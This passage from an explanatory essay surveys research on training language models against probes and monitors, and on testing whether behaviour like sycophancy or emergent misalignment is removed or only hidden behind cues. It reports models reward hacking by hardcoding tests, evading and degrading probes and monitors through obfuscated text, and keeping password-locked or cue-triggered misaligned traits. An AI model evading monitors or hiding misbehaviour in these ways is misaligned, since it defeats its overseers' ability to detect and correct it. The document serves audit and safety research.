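The penalty directly trains the model to lower the estimate of its reliance on gender. A low estimate after training is therefore weak evidence that the screener ignores gender, just as a low probe score is weak evidence after training against the probe. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) states that such penalties assume the explanation faithfully describes the model's behaviour.

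That assumption can fail, for example if a readout adds a fixed bonus to the score whenever *z·v* is above zero. The slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient and gradient × input penalties are zero for every applicant, yet all the men receive the bonus. A network could approximate this with a score that rises steeply between the two groups' values of *z·v*. A shuffle penalty would detect the bonus because it compares the scores before and after a real change in *z·v*. An employer could also detect it without examining the network's internals, by submitting the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name.

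Whether training puts direct pressure on a gender probe depends on the penalty. The gradient penalty contains no term that rewards a lower *z·v*, so it puts little or no direct pressure on the probe. Gradient × input contains *z·v*, which a difference-of-means detector also measures, and gradients flow through it, so it does apply direct pressure by the definition used for detector penalties. But the push on the encoder, which was 2*q*²*c* in the small example, disappears once the readout stops using gender, whereas a penalty on the probe's score would continue for as long as the model represented gender at all.

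Gradient × input is therefore partly a detector penalty, and a developer who uses it should expect some damage to existing probes. Detaching the input factor stops the method from training directly against a presence probe. The method still trains against the estimate of reliance, so that estimate cannot also serve as the held-out audit.

### Independent tests

Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which sells training tools, so tests by people without a stake in the method are more convincing. Delzer and Bender (2026), at the Technical University of Berlin, tested the earlier penalty from *From Hope to Safety* in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. This penalty squares the gradient of the output along a concept direction, much like the gradient penalty above. They applied it to small image classifiers that had already learned a shortcut.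 Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with as few as 10 in the smallest groups.

They ran the method once with correct labels for the shortcut and once with labels from a semi-automatic tool that groups images by the regions a classifier relies on. The table gives accuracy for five of the nine datasets, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Before correction | Penalty with correct labels | Penalty with the tool's labels |
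|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 74.5% | No usable labels |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's image colours | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

With correct labels, the penalty raised average accuracy on eight of the nine datasets and slightly lowered it on the ninth, one of the two cancer datasets. It also beat a projection along the concept direction on eight of the nine. Overall, it came second to a method that Bender had helped develop, which adds altered images to the training data.

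The gender results are the closest to the résumé example. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points on both versions of the hair-colour task, but accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 38% to 56% on one and from 41% to 66% on the other. The labelling tool failed on both versions, so a developer would have needed to know the gender of the people in at least some of the images.

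The penalty was more sensitive to labels than the other methods. With the tool's labels, it made the follicle classifier worse. Its results also changed noticeably on the brightness task, even though the tool's labels there were almost identical to the correct ones. Part of this instability probably comes from the choice of settings, because on most datasets the validation images included only two from each of the smallest groups.

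Delzer and Bender measured accuracy but did not test whether a probe could still detect the shortcut after training. Their experiments support the claim that penalizing reliance can change what an image classifier uses, but the findings on sycophancy and monitoring come from Goodfire's experiments.

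## How can one tell whether a behaviour is gone or only hidden?

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the GCD data with one of these methods, and the model no longer confirms wrong answers on the usual test. That result is consistent with four outcomes.

| Outcome | What it means for the GCD model | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Not learned | Training did not make the model more likely to agree | The model behaves like the original under every cue, and teaching it to agree takes just as much training |
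| Learned behind a cue | The model agrees with wrong answers only in prompts that resemble the training data | Agreement rises with the cue, and by more than in the original model |
| Used but undetected | Agreement still affects some answers, in a form that the old probe misses | The old probe fails, a new one succeeds, and changing what the new one reads changes the answers |
| Represented but unused | The activations show that the user wants a yes, but the answer does not depend on it | A probe succeeds, but changing the concept within its normal range leaves the answers the same |

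These outcomes can overlap. Most language models represent agreement before any fine-tuning, so a model that has not learned to be sycophantic will usually still represent the concept. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer can work through six tests, starting with those that need only the model's outputs:

1. Measure the behaviour on tasks unlike the training data.
2. Repeat the measurement with cues from the training context.
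3. Apply the original probe, a refitted probe and a nonlinear probe.
4. Repeat the probe checks at other layers.
5. Change the concept inside the model and see whether the answers change.
6. Train the model briefly on the unwanted behaviour and see how quickly it appears.

### The ordinary training run as a control

Comparing the trained model with the original shows what training changed, but not which changes came from the method. The developer also needs an ordinary training run with the same data and settings but without the method. Suppose the old probe's AUROC falls from 0.99 on the original model to 0.70 on the model trained with the new method. If it also falls to 0.70 after the ordinary run, the drop probably came from learning the task.

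Ordinary training can also make misalignment depend on a cue. *Conditional misalignment* cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, after ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled a coding task. A developer who saw misalignment rise with a coding cue after using a new method might wrongly blame the method.

Inoculation prompting also needs a control whose prompt changes in the same way between training and testing. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Riché and Warncke trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus, and tested them without those prompts. Some of these prompts suppressed traits they did not mention. In the insecure-code experiment, training with one standard system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce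 emergent misalignment. They call this conditionalization, meaning the model shows a trait much more strongly when a pattern from training is present.

The effect was inconsistent. When the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both habits generalize better. Each result came from one random seed, and Riché and Warncke could not tell how much of the benefit of inoculation came from conditionalization. Still, a developer can check for conditionalization by training one model with an irrelevant prompt. If that model improves as much as the inoculated one, the improvement doesn't depend on the content of the inoculation prompt.

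### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

A model can pass every chat-like test and still misbehave elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al.) describes an Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Later safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained when the models were tested as agents.

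Two tests of what seems to be the same behaviour can also give different results. Preventative steering with a hallucination vector nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with HarmBench requests, but Tang and colleagues found that the same model still complied with 37–43% of unsafe requests on XSTest at the higher steering strengths. A developer who used only HarmBench would have concluded that the model had almost stopped complying with unsafe requests.

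### Traits that return under cues

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the training set, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three reduced misalignment on the usual questions, which are unrelated to the training data. The researchers then added cues from the training data to those questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers without the cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
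|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | A question about fishing, seafood or the sea | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| Harmless chats with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | An instruction to answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | The same instruction | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | Near 0% | A statement that the answer is for a class | 7.1% |

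The first three rows come from GPT-4o and the last from GPT-4.1. In the last experiment, GPT-4o showed almost no effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the cue, so the cue alone does not cause the misalignment.

The measured rate of 0.41% is easy to miss, because a test with 100 answers would contain no misaligned answer about two times in three. The misaligned answers were also concentrated in two of the eight questions, so a developer who left those two out would probably have found none.

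Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss both by changing the model's behaviour everywhere and by tying a change to features of the training prompts. Harmless data can remove only the general change. Suppose the bad examples all contain code, and fitting them requires multiplying the odds of bad behaviour by 100. Ordinary training might multiply the odds by 10 everywhere and by another 10 when code is present. Odds that started at 1:1,000 would then be 1:100 without code and 1:10 with it. Adding harmless examples without code pushes the general factor back to 1, so the factor for code must rise to 100 to fit the bad examples. The odds return to 1:1,000 without code but are still 1:10 with it.

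The same thing could happen after data filtering. A filter that misses some bad examples leaves them mixed with many harmless ones, as in the table's first two rows. The model may then pass the usual tests even if it still misbehaves in contexts that resemble the missed examples.

With inoculation prompting, the cues that brought out the hidden behaviour were harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models later gave misaligned answers under the instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction did not elicit misalignment from the original model or from models trained on secure code.

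In another experiment, 90 training examples matched details of Hitler's biography without naming him, and about 3,000 others were harmless. When asked for their name in the format of those 90 examples, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten more models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In tests without the instruction, the claim was suppressed in nine of the ten. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the claim back at substantial rates. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

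A different inoculation prompt for the same data worked better, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back. So whether a cue test finds anything can depend on the wording of one prompt or on the random seed.

There is less evidence about cues after steering or ablation. Riché and colleagues included preventative steering and concept ablation in an extended version of their cue tests, described next, and report that their conclusions did not change. Neither method adds a fixed phrase that could become a cue, but a model could still associate the trait with the subject or format of the training data.

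### Choosing which cues to test

Nobody can test every prompt, so Riché and colleagues tested six categories. Two were baselines: no system prompt, and a prompt unrelated to the training. The other four were a negation of the inoculation prompt, a sentence with the same structure but different content, a harmless sentence with the same keywords, and a role related to the subject of the training data. For example, they told a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports to act as an employee of a sports shop.

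In three experiments where inoculation prompting left such triggers, all four kinds of prompt brought the unwanted trait back. The basic inoculation adapter left no new triggers. The trait rose slightly under the keyword prompts in one experiment, but it did in the original model too.

The researchers also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model and look for harmful behaviour. They pooled the 50 most effective user prompts for each model and tried them all on every model, because a prompt that works on one model may reveal harmful behaviour in another that the auditor missed. On the pooled prompts, models trained with the basic adapter were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the triggers are absent or much reduced.

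Activations can help a developer choose which cues to test. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average. The training prompt raised this to 48.1%. Requests for unusual tips also increased misalignment. Such indirect triggers are more informative than the training prompt, which explicitly asks for malice.

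For each candidate prompt, the researchers recorded the activation just before the answer began. They measured the cosine between this activation and the average activation on the training prompts, then averaged the cosine over several questions. The table shows the correlation between ranking the prompts by this average cosine and ranking them by how strongly they brought the behaviour back. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

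| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of the prompts' text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A developer could use this measure to rank thousands of prompts without generating any answers, then test the highest-ranked ones. But the developer has to know the training context, and someone still has to think of the candidate prompts. The results are also correlations from one family of models, so they do not show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

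Someone can design a cue to be nearly impossible to find. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models to show an unwanted trait only when the inoculation prompt came with a particular password. They then tried nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one. In all six experiments, all of these produced much less of the trait than the correct password. The researchers see this as a possible safeguard, since a developer could delete the password from users' messages. But an auditor who did not know the password could easily conclude that the trait was absent.

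### How much of the protection depends on the cue

Inoculation can do more than hide a trait behind the training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, a larger reduction than placebo prompts produced. Part of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If inoculation had only made the trait conditional on the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed all the protection.

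Who writes the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, restoring the prompt led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself under that prompt, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts produced no misaligned answers. This fits the explanation that an inoculation prompt leaves the model less to learn when it already makes the training answers likely. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not clearly help.

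Adding written reasoning to the training answers also reduced misalignment. With DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact training prompt was 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning and 3.1% when the answers included reasoning that explained why the user wanted a wrong answer. It was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it, so the explanation accounts for only part of the drop.

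A developer can also teach the model that the trait should not appear without the cue. In most inoculated datasets, every example includes the inoculation prompt, so none shows how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues took the 5% of examples that lacked the unwanted trait, gave them varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up 25% of training. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six experiments, this reduced the trait under prompts that did not ask for it, including kinds of prompt that the training had not covered. But on average the trait still appeared more often than after training on clean data alone, and the models still showed it when asked to.

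The method depends on choosing clean examples reliably. When the researchers mixed examples with the unwanted trait into the clean set, the model showed the trait much more often without being asked. Clean examples that kept the inoculation prompt did little harm, so a developer should leave doubtful examples out of the clean set, even if this makes it smaller.

*Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) reports that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a cue, reduced both the misalignment tied to the inoculation prompt and related conditional misalignment. A held-out audit of the trained model would need cues that this training did not use.

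### Probes and drift without a penalty

If no cue brings the behaviour back, probes can show whether the model still represents the concept. A probe can fail because training penalized the model for triggering it, but also because representations change in ordinary training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) measured these changes in models that wrote Python functions and could see the test case that would score them. A penalty on length made hardcoding the expected result the most rewarding strategy, and the models learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

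Although the reward did not use a probe, the AUROC of general deception probes trained on other kinds of data fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 on the hardcoded solutions. Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase the drift, but a developer who had tested only the penalized model could easily have blamed the penalty for it.

A new probe trained on this task still separated hardcoded from honest solutions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But general deception probes failed whether they were trained before or after the reinforcement learning, so a refitted probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour under investigation as well as new activations from the trained model.

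The fresh probe's perfect score may also partly reflect the form of the answer, because a function that returns a fixed value looks different from one that computes it. The share of the models' answers that called hardcoding acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The general probes may therefore have failed because the models still represented hardcoding as hardcoding but no longer as deceptive. A monitor for hardcoding would catch behaviour that a monitor for deception would miss.

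The best layer to probe depends on the behaviour. In the 28-layer Qwen model that Kwon and colleagues studied, layer 16 was best for predicting which prompts would bring back misalignment, and layer 27 was best for predicting which would bring back capital letters. They suggest that misalignment resembles a character trait, whereas capitalization is a surface habit that forms near the output. A developer who probes only one layer could miss one of these behaviours. Trying many layers raises the chance that one probe scores well by luck, so the developer should choose the layer on one set of examples and report the probe's accuracy on another.

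### When the same behaviour is harder to read

To find out whether an interpretability tool can find a hidden behaviour, researchers often plant one in a model, creating what they call a model organism. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the result depends on the way they plant it. They gave models with about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks:

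- accepting eight false facts about baking cakes
- preferring Italian dishes when the subject is food
- mentioning submarines when the subject is military

They trained 61 models using seven methods. Some methods trained a finished model on example conversations, documents about the quirk or preference pairs, with or without unrelated data. The most realistic method changed part of the preference data in the model's original post-training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when its subject came up, nearly always within six percentage points of the model trained with the most realistic method. On other subjects, the models showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average.

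They then used four tools to look for the quirks. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another amplified the difference between the trained and original models' activations to show how the text changed. The last two translated activations into likely words. For the first two tools, they asked a language model that had not been told about the quirk to infer it from the results.

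The tools' success varied greatly with the training method, even though each method produced the behaviour about equally often. No method consistently made models easier or harder to read across quirks, tools and types of model, though the realistic method often made them harder to read. Quirks were much harder still to find in clean models trained on answers written by the quirky ones.

If a tool finds nothing in a model trained with ablation or steering, the developer should check that the same tool can find the behaviour after ordinary training on the same data. Even if the tool can, ablation or steering may have made the behaviour harder to detect without removing it. The experiment did not include ablation, steering or gradient routing, so their effect on these four tools is unknown.

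### Changing the concept inside the model

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't rely on the concept it detects. To test whether the GCD model relies on agreement, a developer could replace the amount of agreement in one prompt's activation with the amount from another prompt's. If the answers stay the same across many such swaps, the model probably represents agreement along the probe's direction without using it. The amounts should come from real prompts, because an unusually large change can disrupt the answer even if the model doesn't normally use the concept.

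The developer can also measure how strongly a direction must be added to produce the behaviour. Suppose that adding the agreement direction at strength 4 makes the original model confirm half of the wrong answers, and that strength 1 is enough after ordinary training. If the model trained with the new method also needs only strength 1, it is as easy to push into agreeing as the ordinarily trained model, even if it never agrees with wrong answers on the usual test. If it needs strength 4, training has probably not made it more prone to agree. After preventative steering, the developer needs to compute a new direction for this test, because the model may have become less responsive to the old one without losing the trait.

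A developer can also steer a model along an honesty direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) suggests doing this in audits before release, to bring out behaviours from post-training that the model would not otherwise disclose. Because steering has side effects, the developer should apply the same steering to the original model and to the model from the ordinary run. If all three models produce the same confession, it is probably an effect of the steering.

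### Brief further training

The last test is to train the model on a few examples of the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is only suppressed, it should return quickly, as medical or biological knowledge does after some kinds of unlearning. A model trained on clean data in the same format is a better comparison than one from an ordinary run, which already shows the behaviour. The clean-data model has had the same practice at the task without learning the behaviour.

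For example, the clean model might need 500 training examples before it confirms half of the wrong answers. If the model under test needs only 40, it probably kept much of what it had learned. If it also needs about 500, it probably kept little that makes agreement easier to learn. The number of examples should stay small because enough training will teach the behaviour to either model. The developer should also run the test on a copy so that the released model does not learn the behaviour.

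### Choosing among many runs

A developer rarely trains just one model. Suppose an audit misses 5% of bad runs, and the developer trains 20 independent models that are all bad. Each has a 95% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the developer keeps whichever run passes the audit, there is a 64% chance of releasing a bad model. Choosing a run this way selects for a model that the audit misses, even though no gradient has passed through the audit and no reward has depended on it.

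The calculation assumes that the runs pass or fail independently. If they share a flaw that the audit either always catches or always misses, the chance is only 5%. Real runs probably fall somewhere in between. The inoculated Hitler models had nearly the same low rate on the default test but ranged from 0% to 90% under one cue, so runs with the same data and settings can differ greatly in ways a single test does not show. The runs are also not independent if the developer uses what they learn from each failed audit to change the training. They are then searching for a way to pass, which could raise the chance further.

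The probability that a run that passes the audit is good also depends on what share of all runs are good. Suppose the audit passes 95% of good runs and 5% of bad ones.

| Good runs among 20 | Good runs expected to pass | Bad runs expected to pass | Share of passing runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |

A method that rarely works needs a stricter audit than one that usually works. The developer should report how many runs failed, since a pass after 19 failures is much weaker evidence than a pass after none.

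A second, held-out audit that also misses 5% of bad runs, independently of the first, would cut the chance of releasing a bad model from 64% to about 3% if the developer applies it only to the chosen model. If that model fails and the developer tries the other runs that passed the first audit until one passes the second, the chance rises to about 5%, because the second audit is then also used for selection. With enough runs, the developer would eventually find a bad model that passes both.

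## Should developers use these methods on the models they release?

A developer who uses a tool to shape a model can no longer use that tool for a held-out audit of the model. Supporters of training with internals think the gains could be worth losing the tool because other tools would still work. Critics doubt that they would, and expect companies to adopt the methods before anyone knows.

### The case for training with internals

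In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues for researching these methods but says he doesn't know whether using them on the most capable models would be good overall. He points out that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Researchers generally accept such training on a model's outputs but object to it on the chain of thought, and he thinks only experiments can settle whether internals are more like outputs or more like the chain of thought. Internals could also let developers specify things that outputs don't show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

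Nanda argues that an intervention only has to be harder to get around than the wanted rule is to learn. The argument applies to the GCD data but not to Nadaf's bad-advice data, which contain no wanted rule. So it supports using a model's internals to choose between two rules that both fit the data, but offers little support for using them to suppress something the model must learn in order to fit the data.

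Nanda also thinks the harm depends on what the training is for. Training a model to write fewer needless error handlers, or to adapt to a user's language and culture, would probably do little to weaken an audit for deception. Training against reward hacking is riskier, because it might make deception in general harder to detect. Critics of training on the chain of thought worry about ordinary uses too, because they expect developers to optimize the written reasoning to fix one product problem after another until it no longer gives evidence of deception.

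Goodfire wants much finer control than any current method provides. In its essay, it proposes that a language model with a written set of principles examine what each training example would teach and choose which parts to keep. The company expects this approach to replace much of the current guesswork, in which developers add data to remove habits they did not anticipate.

### What critics expect to go wrong

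Critics of Goodfire's proposal reply that the choice applies only to the parts of a gradient that the tools can label correctly. Suppose labelled features account for 80% of the gradient on a GCD confirmation request, and the supervising model rejects every feature labelled as agreement. Any agreement signal in the other 20% still affects the weights. If agreeing were the only way to fit the data, training would keep strengthening that unlabelled signal.

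Goodfire's best answer is its principle of not fighting gradient descent. On the GCD data, calculating also lowers the loss, so the model can fit the data while relying little on the unlabelled signal. But this answer depends on the developer knowing that a desired rule exists and that the model can learn it quickly. Nobody can check this for every habit that a dataset with hundreds of thousands of examples might teach.

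A commenter on Nanda's essay raises a different problem. A developer who trains on a model's outputs can still check its chain of thought for bad behaviour, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the internals. But if a developer trains on the internals and stops seeing bad behaviour there, there is no deeper level to check.

Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may work, and if all probes fail, an activation oracle may still answer questions about the activations. Even if one concept becomes harder to read, others may remain readable. In Countdown, a refitted probe worked after the original had failed, which gives this reply some support. The reply is weaker for developers who lack the labelled examples needed for refitting.

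He also questions how much developers have to lose. Early in 2026, he wrote that he trusted no existing lie detector, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports was experimental and nothing depended on it. This doubt also weakens the case for training with the same tools, though by less, because a concept direction can be good enough to push training towards one of two rules while being too crude to catch rare deception. But a developer could not rely on such a tool to confirm that the training had worked.

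The same commenter expects companies to use any method that seems to fix reward hacking unless someone has already shown that the method only hides the hacking. As evidence, the commenter cites the chain of thought, which Anthropic at first optimized. OpenAI published an experiment on the harm this does. According to the commenter, it still trains on the chain of thought in deliberative alignment, which teaches models to reason about safety rules, and has not shown that this avoids the problem. Nanda answers that such demonstrations are easy and that he would assign one to a junior researcher, but that a demonstration would also have to show that the damaged tool mattered. This was easy for the chain of thought because anyone can read it and it is clearly useful, whereas probes have so far proved useful mainly for catching misuse.

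Nanda's other reassurance is that companies would have to change complicated training systems, which they would do only for a large gain. Commenters disputed this. One estimated that the work would take a few days, and another pointed out that a standard reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, is already much like a linear probe on a model's last layer. Nanda conceded that using a probe in the reward would be only fairly annoying, but he still thought regularly retraining the probe would be hard.

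Smaller companies may adopt the methods first. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a training platform, along with a reproduction of its work on hallucinations. Nanda thinks companies that fine-tune open models are more likely customers than the largest developers, who could build the tools themselves. Smaller companies may have fewer people to run a held-out audit.

### The risk of retraining the tool

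Nanda worries most about tools that developers keep retraining as the model trains. A commenter objected that if a model has moved a concept to a place where a new probe can find it, it will probably move the concept again, but that this is no reason to think the next move will hide it from all probes. Nanda replied that repeatedly refitting the probe creates pressure against the concept being detectable by any probe.

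Even if the commenter is right about each round, the rounds add up. Suppose every refit carries a 1% risk that the model ends up with a code no linear probe can read. The risk after one refit is 1%, but after 50 it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the risk per round is small or practically zero. Libon and colleagues updated their probes after every step, and new linear probes still worked at the end, which suggests a very low risk in their set-up. In the toy network that Fel and colleagues studied, repeatedly refitting a projection did lead to a nonlinear code. Both results come from shorter training runs than those used to produce released models.

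### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire hopes to avoid the conflict by using different tools for training and testing. It would train with tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, and test with activation oracles and automated agents that investigate a model at length. The testing tools are slower, but a developer needs to run them only once before release. The company calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

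Dividing the tools between training and testing works only if training against one doesn't make the other worse, and the test tool catches bad models that the training tool misses.

Yudelson's *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* (2026) tests the first kind of independence. The experiments used Qwen3-8B in the programming task from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where a model can pass by hardcoding the expected result. Training penalized one detector at a time, while the others served as held-out checks. Two language models acted as monitors, a weak one with an AUROC of 0.9 and a strong one with 0.99. Each had one version that read only the answer and another that also read the chain of thought. There were also two probes, one trained on examples of reward hacking in the same kind of problem.

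| Detector penalized in training | What happened to the others |
|---|---|
| Strong language-model monitor | Most became better at separating hacks from honest code |
| Weak language-model monitor | Hacks also evaded the other version of the same monitor, and the probes became less accurate |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors became less accurate, perhaps more so than the other probe |

The comparisons in the table account for the slight loss of accuracy that most detectors showed even without a penalty. The last row is the most troubling for a division of tools, because a linear probe and a language model that reads text seem to have little in common, yet both depended on the text. Both probes read the trained model's answers through a frozen copy of the original model, so their accuracy could fall only because the answers had changed.

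In one run, the model learned to say hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weak monitors stopped rating the hacks as suspicious. The strong monitors began to rate honest code as suspicious as well, because the model praised that code too, and the AUROC of the version that read the reasoning fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes came to rate everything as suspicious.

Yudelson distinguishes two kinds of failure here. A detector is evaded when hacks get lower scores than before, and it is degraded when it can no longer tell hacks from honest answers. The measure of degradation is *d′*, the number of standard deviations between the average score for hacks and the average score for honest answers. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

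AUROC = *Φ*(*d′*/√2),

where *Φ* gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A fall in *d′* from 3.75 to 1.25 accounts for the drop in AUROC in that run. Held-out detectors seemed to be evaded more often than degraded, so a developer could rescue some of them by setting new alarm thresholds after training.

These results come from a few dozen runs with one model on one task, and many of the error bars are wide. Yudelson would not rely on any single correlation. But the researchers could not predict whether training against probes would harm the language-model monitors, or whether training against the monitors would harm the probes, so a developer who calls a tool held-out needs evidence that it stays accurate under the particular training used. The detectors that got worse did so gradually, so a developer could notice the decline by checking them during a run. But if the developer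 adjusts the training in response to those checks, the tool is no longer held out.

The experiments did not measure the second kind of independence, whether one tool catches what another misses. A calculation shows why it matters. Suppose the training tool and the test tool each miss 5% of bad models. If their misses are independent, the test tool still catches 95% of the bad models that got past the training tool. Now suppose that 4% of bad models represent the unwanted concept in a form that neither tool can read, and that the tools otherwise miss bad models independently. Each tool still misses 5% overall. Yet among the bad models that pass the training tool, the test tool misses

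(0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104²) / 0.05 ≈ 0.80.

The test tool looks equally good in both cases when a developer tries it on a random collection of bad models. To see the difference, the developer would have to try it on models that have already passed the training tool. Training could also raise the 4%, because it doesn't penalize a form that the training tool cannot read.

Linear probes, difference-of-means directions and SAEs could share such a blind spot, because they all look for concepts along directions in the activations. Goodfire is more hopeful about activation oracles, which can learn more complicated codes. But an oracle learns from the activations of existing models, so it may not recognise a code that appears only under a new kind of training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, how well each of the four tools tested worked, including an oracle, depended on how the model had learned its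 quirk.

The proposed test tools also need to improve on reading the transcript alone. Anthropic researchers tested this with a pipeline called CHIVE, in which a language model read a transcript and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour in it. Some versions could also use an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None did better than a version that only read the transcript. Exposing a hidden motive is a different task, and the transcript would help less with it. Still, the result gives little reason to trust these tools as the main check on a released model.

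### Conditions for using internals

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Yudelson quotes, accepts that there is no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but never on reasoning. He insists, however, that developers keep some test that reveals what a model is really thinking, and that they not train on that test or "anything remotely similar to it". This rule would let them train on some internals if they protect others. But it is hard to judge what counts as "similar", because the detectors in Yudelson's experiments affected one another in unexpected ways.

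Kokotajlo thought the chain of thought was the best candidate for the protected test, though he would prefer several. One advantage of probes in this role is that a developer can train new ones on other data or at other layers, and refit them after the model's training. If the reasoning moves out of the chain of thought, another monitor reading the same text won't find it.

Whether developers should use these methods also depends on how much of the relevant computation the tool captures. A linear probe for plans to avoid being shut down may read only a small trace of the planning. The model could easily move that trace and go on planning, and if avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, training would strongly favor preserving the plan. A tool that captured most of the computation would leave fewer ways around it. Training is also more likely to succeed if it steers a model away from a habit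 early and the habit isn't useful for anything else.

This is hard to apply because nobody can yet measure what share of the computation a tool captures. Even if a model needs the concept for other purposes, the tool may stop being able to read it. A commenter suggested that usefulness would keep a representation readable, but Byrnes replied that the model could keep an accurate representation that the tool can no longer read. This happened with the original probe in Countdown when gradients passed through it.

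Byrnes defends using interpretability in the training loop, but for developers of today's language models his essay is closer to an objection. His example is human compassion. A person can feel distress at the belief that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside its learned picture of the world. He claims this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately, though he adds that human social instincts are less reliably kind than this design would suggest. Language models lack that separation, and he agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforward use on them is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability becomes good enough to withstand optimization.

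For probe rewards, the experiments suggest more specific conditions:

- No gradient should pass through the probe.
- An honest way to earn the reward should be easy to learn.
- A limit such as a KL penalty should keep the text from drifting into a style that fools the probe.
- At least one accurate detector should remain that training has not affected.

The strength of the penalty is harder to set. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, some models trained against a probe learned to describe hardcoding as good engineering, to admit the hack outside the graded part of the answer, or to fill the text with noise. Taufeeque and colleagues found that stronger KL and probe penalties made honest solutions much more likely in all four models they tested. At high enough settings, the honest models passed as many tests as models that never had a reason to cheat. Wong and colleagues instead found that a larger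 penalty led models to evade detection more often, perhaps because their problems were harder and the model had less to gain from honesty. A developer would therefore have to test the penalty on each new task.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes stricter rules. Under these rules, a developer would teach the model no new capabilities during or after training on internals, evaluate the version from before that training, and make that version equally available. The concern is that later training could bring back bad behaviour in a form that interpretability tools miss.

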